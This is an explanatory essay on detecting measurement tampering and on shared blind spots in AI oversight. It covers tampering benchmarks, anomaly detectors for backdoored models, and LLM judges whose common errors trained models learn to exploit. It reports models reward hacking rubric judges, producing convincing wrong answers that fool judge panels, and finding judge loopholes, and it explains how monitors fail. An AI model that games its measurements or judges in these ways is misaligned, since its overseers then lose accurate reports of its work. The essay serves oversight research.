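A component either fails independently of the others or fails at the same time as the whole group because of a common cause. The fraction β is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause.

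For measurements, a failure means reading positive when the outcome is bad. Suppose that each of three measurements misses 10% of bad outcomes. If the misses are independent, all three miss together with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. If a fifth of the misses have a common cause, so that β = 0.2, the calculation is approximately:

```
all three miss  ≈  β Q  +  ((1 − β) Q)³
                =  0.02  +  0.08³
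                =  0.0205
```

This is about 2.05%, some twenty times the figure for independent misses. Adding measurements shrinks only the second term:

| Number of measurements | All miss, independent | All miss, a fifth with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0003% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | just over 2% |

However many measurements the overseer adds, the rate never falls below 2%.

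In this model, a detector trained on mixed readings would learn about independent misses, while more than 97% of the fake positives it has to catch come from the common cause. Out of 1,000 bad outcomes, about 20.5 get past all three measurements, 20 of them through the common cause. About 220 more produce mixed readings, all from independent misses, because the common cause in this model never affects just one or two measurements.

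A value of 0.2 is high for well-designed machinery. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* gives typical values of 1% to 10%, uses 20% for a "poorly separated" system, and predicts more sharing where components have the same environment, design or maintenance. At 5%, the three measurements would all miss about 0.59% of bad outcomes, nearly six times the rate if their misses were independent. These values are for physical equipment, and tests that one person wrote from one reading of a problem could easily share more of their misses than pumps do.

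Variety helps only if it includes the part that fails. An event-assessment handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, mentions a 1998 incident at the Sequoyah plant in which the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven feedwater pumps. Using different drives is supposed to protect against common failures, but both types of pump relied on packing. Tests with very different inputs can share a weakness in a similar way if their author misunderstood what the function was supposed to do.

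The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a cause of failure affects either one component or the whole group. The NRC's risk models use a more detailed version, the alpha-factor model, which gives separate probabilities to causes that affect two components, three components and so on. Suppose half of the shared misses in the example involve only two of the three measurements. All three then miss about 1.17% of the time instead of 2.05%, according to the handbook's formula. When a shared cause makes only two measurements miss, the third usually doesn't, so a consistency-based detector has a disagreement to detect.

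All these figures assume that bad outcomes occur independently of the measurements. An AI that learns from rewards may violate that assumption. If buying power is cheaper than generating it and earns the same reward, the plant may end up buying power every day, and all three meters will miss the failure every time.

### Where the argument stops

A gap in only some of the measurements can still cause them to disagree. If the overseer moves one of the three meters from the delivery line to the generator, the idle plant gives readings of 100, 100 and 0. Two readings indicate that the plant generated 100 megawatts, and the third indicates that it didn't. A broken generator meter would produce the same readings, so the conflict doesn't identify the cause, but it gives the overseer a reason to investigate. Adding a different measurement, such as fuel use, could also produce a conflict.

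Readings taken over time can also distinguish states that look alike at any one moment. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) show in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* that monitors which check each moment's readings separately miss every attack that changes the physical system but leaves the meters alone. Monitors that also use a model of how the system behaves over time can catch some of these attacks. For instance, if a plant's turbines need an hour to reach full power, deliveries that jump from 0 to 100 megawatts in a minute can't all come from the turbines.

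Even these monitors fail if the attacker can match the expected behaviour throughout, because the whole record is then the same in both states. Secret test signals don't rule out such attacks either, at least in the linear systems that Pasqualetti and colleagues study. The signal adds the same amount to both records, so it doesn't change the difference between them.

The proof doesn't apply to a detector that also receives the AI's actions, because it has more information than m(s). For example, anyone who reads `return 2 * x` can see that the function ignores `y`, and a record of the plant's purchases would expose the idle generator.

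The tampering probe, exclusion fine-tuning, dirtiness probing and PACE all fall into this group, so they can in principle give different scores to two cases with identical readings. But their training labels depend only on the readings and on whether a case is in the trusted set. If an honest plant and an idle one are both in the untrusted set and both read 100, 100, 100, they get the same label, and training does not reward a detector for telling them apart. A detector may still distinguish them if the idle plant happens to look strange or resemble cases with mixed readings.

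The measurement predictor may not represent the difference. To predict three meters on the delivery line, a model needs to compute g + b, which it can do from the customers' demand without computing g. Roger and colleagues suggest that a predictor for their function data might similarly look only for errors or omissions in the lines of code that each test runs, without determining whether the function is correct. Such a predictor would correctly forecast two passes for the doubling function, and its activations might contain no information about the missing `y` for a probe to find.

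## What the tampering benchmarks show

In 2023, Roger and colleagues tried these methods on four datasets they had built for the purpose. In three of the datasets, fooling every measurement usually takes several separate tricks. In the fourth, function correctness, a fake positive is a wrong program that passes five to ten intact tests, so a single gap shared by all the tests is enough to fool them. No method beat the simplest baselines on that dataset, although the tampering probe did best on the other three.

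### The four datasets

The vault dataset consists of short Python programs built from 105 hand-written action templates. A protector takes one to four actions, then a robber takes three to five. The 29 easy templates never leave a reading positive after the diamond is gone, so the researchers used only these to build the trusted set. They made eight versions of the dataset, each missing a random quarter of the hard actions.

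GPT-4 wrote the generated stories. In each, an AI must earn a set profit by a deadline, and the story ends after describing a plan but before anyone carries it out. GPT-4 then predicted the three readings, which are what an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a phone call to the bank and the transaction records. GPT-4 also judged whether the account would really hold the money, and that judgment is treated as the true outcome. The untrusted stories are deliberately hard. In some, the AI earns its profit by hacking or forgery, which sounds like tampering but isn't. In others, a group of hackers tries to convince the auditor that the AI has failed.

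Roger and colleagues call their text properties dataset "very artificial and convoluted". A language model receives a passage and a list of conditions, each paired with changes to make if the passage meets it. The last condition always calls for the same three changes: adding expressions of joy, confident predictions and a disguised reference to a film. The outcome is whether the original passage meets that last condition. The readings record whether the rewritten passage contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference.

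One fake positive starts from a patent text about part of an engine. It doesn't meet the last condition, but its technical tone triggers "hopeful and happy anticipation", its scientific language triggers a discussion of prediction markets, and its niche topic triggers a reference to an action film. All three readings are accurate, but only about what they measure. The rewritten passage contains three decoys, like the hard rock in the vault, and each could appear without the others.

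For each dataset, the researchers looked for the smallest pretrained model that could predict the readings well:

| Dataset | Training cases | Model | Fake positives in training | Fake positives in validation | Prediction AUROC, single readings | Prediction AUROC, all readings positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 25,000 | Codegen 350M | 8% | 40% | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Generated stories | 3,825 | Pythia 1.4B | 13% | 13% | 0.92 | 0.91 |
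| Text properties | 5,313 | MPT 7B | 2% | 21% | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Function correctness | 113,560 | Codegen 2B | 4.5% | 40% | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The last two columns measure how well the model predicts readings, not how well anything detects fake positives.

### Tampering that comes in parts

The researchers compared the methods with two simple baselines. One is the measurement predictor itself, which may already give fake positives slightly lower scores. The other is a pretrained model fine-tuned only on the trusted set to predict whether all the readings are positive, in the hope that it learns to recognise the outcome, even in harder cases. As a ceiling, the researchers trained a probe on the predictor's activations using the true outcomes, which a real overseer would not have.

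In the vault, all four methods beat the baselines. The tampering probe reached an AUROC of 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Roger and colleagues showed how an overseer without true labels could choose a threshold for raising an alarm. They fitted two bell curves to the scores of the all-positive cases, treated the lower curve as the fake positives, and aimed to let 5% of them through. The tampering probe let through 3.8% and the dirtiness probe 3.5%.

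The researchers contradict themselves about how good the vault results are. They write in one part of the paper that no method comes close to the ceiling, but they show four methods doing so in a summary table. In the discussion, they describe the methods as "almost matching" the ceiling on both the vault and the stories. They are pessimistic again in their post about the work, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*.

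The pessimistic version is easier to defend for the stories. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, who later repeated part of the experiment, report in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025) that the tampering probe scored 0.86 there, against a nearly perfect ceiling. For the vault, whether the pessimistic version holds depends on what counts as close to the ceiling. The probe scored 0.93, which means it misranks 7 of every 100 pairs of one real and one fake positive.

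Success in the vault is also limited evidence. The researchers excluded cases where the diamond was safe but at least one reading would have been positive without it, which made up half the data they generated. The detectors therefore never had to recognise a real success with a faked reading alongside it. In another test, the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, and the detectors did about as well as before. They take this as a hint that the models mostly pick up patterns in the data that have little to do with understanding code.

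The tampering probe did best on the stories, and dirtiness probing and PACE did somewhat worse. Exclusion fine-tuning and the baselines either failed or tended to rank fake positives above real ones. On an easier version of the stories, in which the AI's way of earning money rarely sounded like tampering, the tampering probe and dirtiness probing made almost no errors. The original stories may therefore have been hard mainly because the detectors had to distinguish fraud against the auditor from fraud against everyone else.

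The tampering probe also came first on text properties, well above the baselines but far below the ceiling.

### Wrong programs that pass every test

For function correctness, the researchers collected about 11,000 programming problems from APPS and MBPP and added 38,215 problems written by AI. Some of the programs in the dataset solve these problems correctly. AI models wrote the others to fail some tests but not all, for example by mishandling an unusual input. The training set contains about 41,000 real positives, 46,000 programs that pass only some of their tests, and 5,100 fake positives.

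The labels also have a shared blind spot. For the AI-written problems, the researchers treated GPT-4's program as the correct solution, and they estimated its error rate at below 5%. They also used these solutions to compute the expected answers for the AI-written tests. If GPT-4's program is wrong, the expected answers are wrong in the same way, so the program passes and counts as a real positive. This probably lowers every AUROC a little, including the ceiling.

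One of the programs that Roger and colleagues print shows how a fake positive arises. The function should return the prime factors of a number, an empty list for numbers below 2, and `None` for anything that isn't a whole number. It begins like this:

```
def factorize(n):
    if n < 2:
        return []
    if not isinstance(n, int):
        return None
```

The two checks are in the wrong order. One of the six tests expects `None` for 1.5, but 1.5 is below 2, so the function returns an empty list and fails that test. It passes the other five, so this is a mixed case.

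If the test had used 2.5 instead, the first check would let it through, the second would catch it, and the function would pass all six tests while still being wrong about 1.5. Changing one digit in one test would turn a mixed case into a fake positive without changing the function.

On this dataset, none of the four methods beat the simplest baselines, and the tampering probe did worse than the baselines. The ceiling was lower than on the other datasets but still well above the baselines. Roger and colleagues write that they were surprised that the baselines performed better.

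### Why the methods failed on programs

Roger and colleagues don't know whether the methods have a real weakness here or the dataset is too unlike real tampering. They stress that the function data has no cases in which a failed attempt at tampering leaves strong evidence. That can't be the whole explanation, because the text properties data has no such cases either, since its readings can also conflict by chance, and the tampering probe still beat the baselines there.

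The researchers mostly blame weak prediction. If a model can barely predict which tests a program will pass, its activations may contain little for a probe to detect. But the model for text properties was about as weak, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.75. The function model scored 0.77 and 0.80 in the main results, though an appendix lists 0.82 and 0.73 for the same model. Weak prediction probably lowered all the scores on the function data, but it doesn't explain why the tampering probe was no longer ahead.

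A more promising difference is that fake positives in text properties consist of separate parts. The patent text needed three decoys, and a passage with only one or two of them would have given mixed readings. Training a probe on mixed cases therefore exposes it to the same parts that make up a complete fake. Roger and colleagues chose this structure because they are more confident of handling it. A bug that no test reaches is closer to a single trick that makes every measurement wrong at once, since nothing has to go wrong separately for each test.

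Ordinary bugs cause the mixed results in the function data, but that does not explain the failure. The fake positives contain bugs too, so a probe that had learned to recognise bugs would have done well even if it had learned nothing about tampering.

Whether a probe can learn this depends on what the predictor represents, which may be only whether anything goes wrong in the code that each test runs. When `factorize` is tested with 1.5, something goes wrong, and a probe could learn to treat this as a sign of a mixed case. With 2.5, nothing goes wrong in any of the six tests, so that sign is absent and the function gets the same score as a correct one. A complete fake has none of the telltale signs here, whereas in the vault it has more of them than a partial fake.

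If the predictor's activations instead represented that the two checks were in the wrong order, regardless of the tests, the probe could still catch the fake positive. The ceiling, a probe trained on true outcomes, did much better than the baselines, which suggests that the activations do contain some information of this kind. But that probe may have detected differences in style instead. The correct programs are solutions, while many of the wrong ones were written by AI models instructed to make them fail, so the two groups may not be written in the same way.

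The baselines may also have had an advantage. A predictor that can't identify which bugs the tests will miss may give any suspicious program a lower chance of passing, which makes its predictions less accurate but helps it detect tampering. The baseline trained on the trusted set learns from short programs that are either correct or fail every test, so it may learn what correct code looks like. Neither baseline depends on the tests disagreeing.

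These results fit the argument that disagreement helps little against a shared blind spot, but they don't prove it. Dirtiness probing and PACE don't learn from mixed cases, and they failed too, so something other than the lack of useful disagreement must have contributed. The tampering probe may also have learned to measure program length. A cleaner experiment would use the same programs and predictor in two versions, one where the fake positives come from tests that miss a bug and one where they come from overwritten test results. None of the four datasets includes that comparison.

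The results also come from fixed data. Roger and colleagues state that they "did not apply any optimization pressure to evade measurement tampering detection", so no AI in these experiments learned to get past a detector. This matters especially for the function data, which has about nine partial failures for every fake positive. An AI rewarded for passing every test would probably produce fewer partial failures, leaving fewer for the tampering probe.

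### Later experiments

Other researchers were slow to use the datasets. One reviewer of the researchers' post was disappointed that the paper had only two citations at the time, and had seen no work on the forum that used the benchmarks directly. The reviewer also doubted that anyone could build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI to do. In another comment on the post, someone offers a trained measurement predictor for the vault to anyone who wants to replicate the results.

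Daniels and colleagues repeated the vault and story experiments in 2025, averaging over eight random seeds. The tampering probe again did best, with AUROCs of 0.985 in the vault and 0.961 on the stories. They quote the original results as 0.95 and 0.86 but warn against comparing the two sets of figures directly. They suspect that random starting weights and the order of the training data made the measurement predictors differ.

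If their explanation is right, the original rankings also deserve some caution. On the stories, the share of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 14% to about 4% with what was meant to be the same method. Given a change that large, a lead of 0.93 over 0.91 in the vault doesn't mean much.

Daniels and colleagues were mainly testing their own method, ACE, which ignores the readings on untrusted cases. It trains two classifiers that must both give the right answer on the trusted set, where the outcome occurred exactly when all the readings were positive. It then finds the untrusted cases where one classifier leans towards "no" and the other towards "yes", and trains the two to disagree more confidently about them. Ideally, one classifier ends up tracking the outcome and the other the readings. ACE scored within 0.01 of the tampering probe in the vault. On the stories, it scored well above the baselines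 but still below the probe.

Because ACE doesn't need mixed readings, Daniels and colleagues suggest that it may be useful against an AI sophisticated enough never to leave traces of failed tampering. It could also help with shared blind spots for the same reason, since an incorrect program that passes every test is another case where the readings don't match the outcome. However, they didn't try ACE on function correctness, where it would need some adjustment. The version they used assumes that the two classifiers should disagree on at least 10% of untrusted cases, but only 5% of the untrusted programs are fake positives, so ACE would push the classifiers to disagree about programs where the tests are right. The researchers also acknowledge that the classifiers may end up disagreeing about some unrelated feature, as long as both still do well on the trusted set.

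Newer datasets are closer to the behaviour of real agents but serve a different purpose. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 labelled records of AI agents working on software and research problems, from 21 models and 403 tasks. METR, which evaluates AI systems, built it because no public dataset had reliable labels for measuring how well AI monitors catch misbehaviour in realistic settings. Researchers can use it to test a monitor that reads what an agent did, but it doesn't replicate the 2023 experiments.

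Work on detecting anomalies inside models has produced mixed results on related problems. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors on models with planted quirks. Some worked very well on particular tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.98 for language models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the input. A backdoor gives the model an unusual route to its output, whereas `factorize` passes the test with 2.5 by running the same check as a correct program.

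## AI judges that make the same errors, and training against them

The tampering benchmarks used fixed data, so nothing in them had adapted to the measurements. Experiments with AI judges include models that do adapt. Where no test suite or answer key exists, developers often have one language model grade another's answers, then train the graded model to earn good grades. A grade is a measurement, like a test result or a meter reading, and a wrong answer that every judge accepts is a fake positive. Researchers can count how often this happens on questions with known answers.

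### How often models err together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. On the second leaderboard, each question has three wrong options, so random picks would match a third of the time, but pairs matched 60% of the time on average. On the first, where most questions have ten options, random picks would match 12.7% of the time, but pairs matched 42.3% of the time on average.

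More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models with nothing in common would match more often than chance. Mistakes in the answer key would also look like shared errors, and they would make up a growing share of the "errors" as models improve. This could explain part of the trend, though probably not a gap as large as 60% against 33%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds the same trend with a different measure, which adjusts for accuracy and uses the probability each model gives to each option. It also reports that instruction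 tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, makes the trend stronger.

Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges. Each judge marked the other models' answers against its own, so when a judge and a candidate had made the same mistake, the judge marked it as correct. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves.

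Pairs of models don't settle how often a whole panel fails. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different developers solve the same problems separately and counted how often all four gave the same wrong answer. Liu calls this rate the shared-error floor, because no method that looks for disagreement can catch these cases:

| Benchmark | Subject | Problems | All four models agree on a wrong answer |
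|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Competition mathematics | 60 | 0% |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 500 | 0.4% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 1,319 | 1.4% |
| GPQA | Graduate science | 198 | 3.0% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad mathematics | 674 | 4.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge, up to ten options | 1,000 | 14.3% |

Liu concludes that the floor is near zero in mathematics and higher in science. The figures only partly support this, since the olympiad problems have a higher floor than the science questions.

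Liu also derives a formula for the floor:

```
floor  =  s^M  ×  product over j = 0, …, M−1 of  ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j)

k  =  1/ρ − 1
```

M is the number of models, a is their average accuracy, ρ is the correlation between their errors, and s is the chance that a model that errs gives the most common wrong answer. Suppose four models are each right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.5. All four then err on 7% of problems, compared with 0.16% if their errors were independent. If s is 0.9, all four give the same wrong answer on 4.6% of problems.

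With eight such models, the figure drops to 1.8%. This floor depends on the size of the panel, unlike the one in the common-cause model for pumps and meters, because each additional juror might disagree with the others. The formula also predicts far too high a figure on MMLU-Pro, 41%, because several wrong options there are popular. A version that measures the popularity of each wrong option predicts 15.5%.

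The six GPQA questions on which all four models were marked wrong illustrate shared errors, though in two cases the answer was right and the grading software failed to recognise its format. On another question, all four models gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole where the key has 11.44 kilojoules per gram, which Liu describes as the same quantity in another unit. On a question about a particle accelerator, all four made the same modelling assumption and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. One of the remaining two questions involved a standard association between a spectral line and its source, and the other involved missing labels for a molecule's three-dimensional structure.

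Liu counts four of the six as real errors, and a lenient examiner might count three. That is too few to estimate a rate with confidence, but the errors are of a recognisable kind, in which a convention that every model has learned leads them all to the same answer. Arithmetic slips, by contrast, tend to differ from model to model.

### Why scores can't reveal a common error

Many judges give scores instead of answers. Afrin and Shihab study a panel whose scores researchers have already put on a common scale, and write the list of scores for an answer a to a prompt x as:

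```
r(x, a)  =  q(x, a)·1  +  b(x)  +  e(x, a)
```

Here q is the true quality of the answer, and 1 is a list of ones, because quality adds the same amount to every judge's score. The list b gives each judge's general leniency or strictness on that prompt. The list e contains the errors that vary from answer to answer, and each judge's errors average zero over the answers the generator might give. Several judges make a common-mode error together for the same reason, so it adds the same amount to each of their entries in e.

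The proof that the scores can't identify such an error takes two lines. Choose any function h of the answers that averages zero, add it to the quality, and subtract it from every judge's error:

```
q′ = q + h        e′ = e − h·1

q′·1 + b + e′  =  q·1 + h·1 + b + e − h·1  =  r
```

Every score stays the same, and so does every statistic calculated from the scores. Suppose that three judges all give answer A an 8 and answer B a 6, and that the generator produces the two equally often. These scores are consistent with A being better. They are equally consistent with h being −3 for A and +3 for B, in which case A deserves a 5 and B a 9, and all three judges overrate A by three points and underrate B by three.

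This applies the argument about identical readings to scores. It holds for any number of judges and makes no assumption about the shape of their errors. Outside information about the quality of some answers, or a firm assumption such as a maximum possible quality, would rule out some choices of h. One stronger judge is not enough as a reference. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise in the reference looks exactly like an error that all the other judges share. A second reference can separate the two, but only if its errors are unrelated to those of the first reference and the judges.

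Disagreement between judges still carries information. Suppose that each judge's error is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u, all independent of one another, and that the judges are equally lenient. For a panel of J judges:

```
variance of the panel's average error  =  Var(c) + Var(u)/J
expected disagreement                  =  Var(u) × (J − 1)/J
```

Disagreement here means the average squared distance between the judges' scores and the panel's mean. The shared error c affects the panel's mean but cancels out of the disagreement, which therefore measures only the individual error that averaging can reduce. Four judges with a shared variance of 1 and an individual variance of 0.2 have a disagreement of 0.15, and their mean has an error variance of 1.05. Four judges with no shared error and an individual variance of 2 have ten times the disagreement, 1.5, but their mean has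 less than half the error variance, 0.5. A panel that disagrees more can therefore be more reliable.

### How optimisation finds errors

A rare shared error does little harm until someone picks the highest-scoring of many answers, which favours those that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab prove that, apart from any general leniency, the winner among K answers is overrated on average by at most √(2v log K), where v measures the spread of the panel's average error. If v is 1, the limit is about 1.2 points for two answers, 2.6 for 32 and 3.7 for a thousand.

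The limit grows slowly, but it holds only if extreme errors are no more common than in a bell curve, and only if this stays true during the search. Training changes the kind of answers a model gives, and the judges' errors on the new answers may not resemble their errors on the old ones.

Some errors are harmless however strong the optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a judge that adds the same constant to every score. The best answer still comes first, so training against this judge is as good as training against the true scores. An error does damage when it favours some answers over others and the optimiser can reach the favoured ones.

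Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove when leaving something out of the score must eventually cause harm. In their model, a person's utility U rises with each of L attributes. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states s are possible, and C also rises with every attribute, so increasing one leaves less room for the others. Each attribute k has a minimum value, b_k. A machine maximises a proxy score that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.

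The paper's first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every ignored attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the machine could raise its score by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase one that counts toward the score.

One of their examples is a service that recommends content. The person values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the service starts with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total utility of 16, no value can fall below zero, and the proxy counts only the first two. Shifting resources towards those two raises utility until it peaks at 20, when all four values are 5. After that, utility falls but the proxy keeps rising, so someone who watched only the proxy would still see improvement.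 The proxy reaches its maximum at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where utility is only 14.1.

The second theorem covers losses of any size. It concerns the following condition:

```
for every level u, the set of possible states with U(s) ≥ u is compact
```

Compact here means closed and bounded, so no attribute can grow or shrink forever while utility stays at u or above. The condition holds if and only if every incomplete proxy is dangerous. A proxy is dangerous if, for every level u and every attribute it ignores, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or lower, provided that the attribute's lowest possible value is low enough.

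A simple case shows how the condition can fail. Let utility be A + B and the constraint A + B ≤ 10. A machine that maximises A alone can drive B down forever, but each unit of B lost allows one more unit of A, so utility never has to fall below 10. The theorem applies only if gains in the measured attributes eventually stop making up for losses in the missing one. The theorem also assumes an optimiser that gets as close as possible to the best proxy score, whereas real training usually stops earlier. It deals with attributes that come in degrees, so it doesn't directly cover a yes-or-no outcome such as whether a function adds.

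### Judges with the right rubric and the wrong answer

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to the setting of this theorem. A rubric lists weighted criteria for a good answer, and a judge decides which ones an answer meets. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. Three frontier models from different companies served as a reference panel and were not used in training. The weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

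During training with the weak judge, the model began to earn credit for criteria that had not earned it credit before, and the whole panel rejected a growing share of these new credits. The share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits, but both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They gave full credit for partly met criteria, treated implied content as stated, and accepted answers that were merely on the right topic.

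A better judge helped a lot. But the researchers also had the three panel members compare the original model with the medical model trained using the strong judge. The panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

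The judges could apply the rubric, but the rubric was incomplete. About 90% of its weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. A stronger judge or a larger panel using the same rubric would have the same gap. This pattern resembles the recommendation example, with conciseness as the ignored attribute. However, the evidence is only a correlation from one training run per setting, and the panel's judgments of overall quality may have their own blind spots.

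### Answers that convince every judge

The rubric experiment used its panel only for monitoring, but *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) also trained a model against a panel. In the main experiment, a small Qwen3 model wrote several answers to each school mathematics problem and judged its own answers without an answer key. Training pushed the model towards the answers it had accepted and away from those it had rejected. Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low with an answer format that left little room for reasoning.

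After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 new problems had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy had fallen from 21% to 20%. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed, so rewarding the judge's approval had caused the gap to widen.

The model's new mistakes also fooled judges that had taken no part in the training:

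| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three at once | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the mildest of three runs. On average across the runs, all three judges together accepted 65% of wrong answers after training.

If the judges had erred independently, multiplying their individual rates shows that they would have unanimously accepted 24% of wrong answers before training and 47% after it. They actually did so for 44% and 55%. Shared errors therefore explain nearly half of the panel's failures before training but only a small part afterwards, when the bigger problem was that each judge on its own accepted most wrong answers.

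Training also removed disagreement between the judges that a detector could have used. After training, all three judges accepted wrong answers on 255 problems where they had not all accepted the model's earlier answer. None of them had accepted the earlier answer on 117 of these problems, and they had been split on the other 138.

When Zhou rewarded only answers that all three judges accepted, the model learned to convince more judges of wrong answers. The share of wrong answers that passed the panel rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a larger Qwen judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

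The effect depends on how often the model is wrong, since the pass rate can't exceed accuracy by more than the share of wrong answers. When Zhou let the model reason, its accuracy was 84% and the gap between the pass rate and accuracy was under nine percentage points. The effect also doesn't always appear. With a Gemma model as both writer and judge, the pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and not at all in the other two.

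### Which errors a model picks up

A model might memorise the answers that a judge wrongly rewarded, which would do little harm on new questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested this in 814 training runs. Two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer scored 0, and "I don't know" scored 0.5.

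The wrong answers that models learned from a judge's rewards were mostly specific to the training questions. On those questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained against it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but the difference fell to 3 points on new questions.

Rejections had a different effect when they fell on one kind of question. The training questions included twelve about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, that the Llama model answered correctly. A strict judge rejected eleven of these answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the 187 other former capitals it had known. It still knew most of them, since it got 94% of the refused ones right when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". When they changed only those twelve verdicts by hand in a more lenient setting, refusals on new questions rose from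 5% to 90%.

A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent the loss. The judges shared the doubt about former states, so the vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two models refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. Overall accuracy and refusal rate looked about the same as for a model trained with random rejections at the same rate.

These are right answers that judges reject, the reverse of fake positives. Yue and Vance found that wrongly rewarded answers did not spread to new questions, while the effects of rewarding an answer's form did. Training against a judge that favoured long answers produced longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Looking convincing is probably closer to a form than to a fact about one question, which may explain why Zhou found convincing mistakes on new problems. Yue and Vance also used a penalty that kept each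 model close to its original behaviour, which may have limited how far other errors could spread.

A judge's error also has no effect on training until the model makes the mistake that the judge accepts. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) define exposure as how often a model produces a type of bad answer multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. If a model gives 256 answers per training step, a type that makes up 4% of them and passes 30% of the time earns about three rewards per step. A type that passes 90% of the time but makes up only 0.3% of answers earns fewer than one on average.

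To test this, the researchers taught a small model 14 types of empty or meaningless answer at different rates and then trained it against seven judges. Twelve of the 36 main runs led to exploitation. In all twelve, the model first exploited the type with the highest exposure, but that type had the judge's highest acceptance rate in only six. Every case occurred on hard problems, where few honest answers earn a reward and a successful trick stands out. In two further runs, the researchers added a rule to block the type that the model had previously exploited. This delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps, and the model then exploited another type.

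Without the special teaching, these types made up only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers, and the three control runs showed no exploitation. A gap that all judges share can therefore go unexploited if the model never produces an answer that falls into it. This does not protect against plausible mistakes, which a model can already make before training. Zhou's model initially got about four problems in five wrong, and its judge accepted two thirds of those wrong answers, so the model was rewarded for mistakes from the first training step.

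### What a panel adds

Panels reduce the errors that their members don't share. Liu found that errors correlated at 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family, and 0.47 between models of different families. On the 2024 AIME problems, a vote among four different models was right 70% of the time, compared with 43% for a vote among 32 answers from a single model. When the four models agreed on a MATH-500 problem, they were right 99.5% of the time. On GPQA, where they share more misconceptions, their unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time.

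Afrin and Shihab found a smaller gain for judges that score answers. Their panels of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did, and overstated the quality of the answer they picked by less. Selecting by the panel's average score gave a correct answer on 10% of test problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32 candidates. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat the plain average at picking correct answers.

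One judge with different weaknesses can be more useful than several similar ones. Lyu and colleagues included a judge that almost never accepted any of the 14 types, and no model trained against it exploited any of them. If a panel requires unanimous approval, adding such a judge would reduce its exposure to those types to nearly zero, but wouldn't help with mistakes that this judge also accepts.

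### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to recompute the answer and reject the model's when in doubt had little effect, and it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Zhou's most effective remedy was to require the same judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. The share fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the model's answer the whole time. With a Llama judge, it fell to 3.5%.

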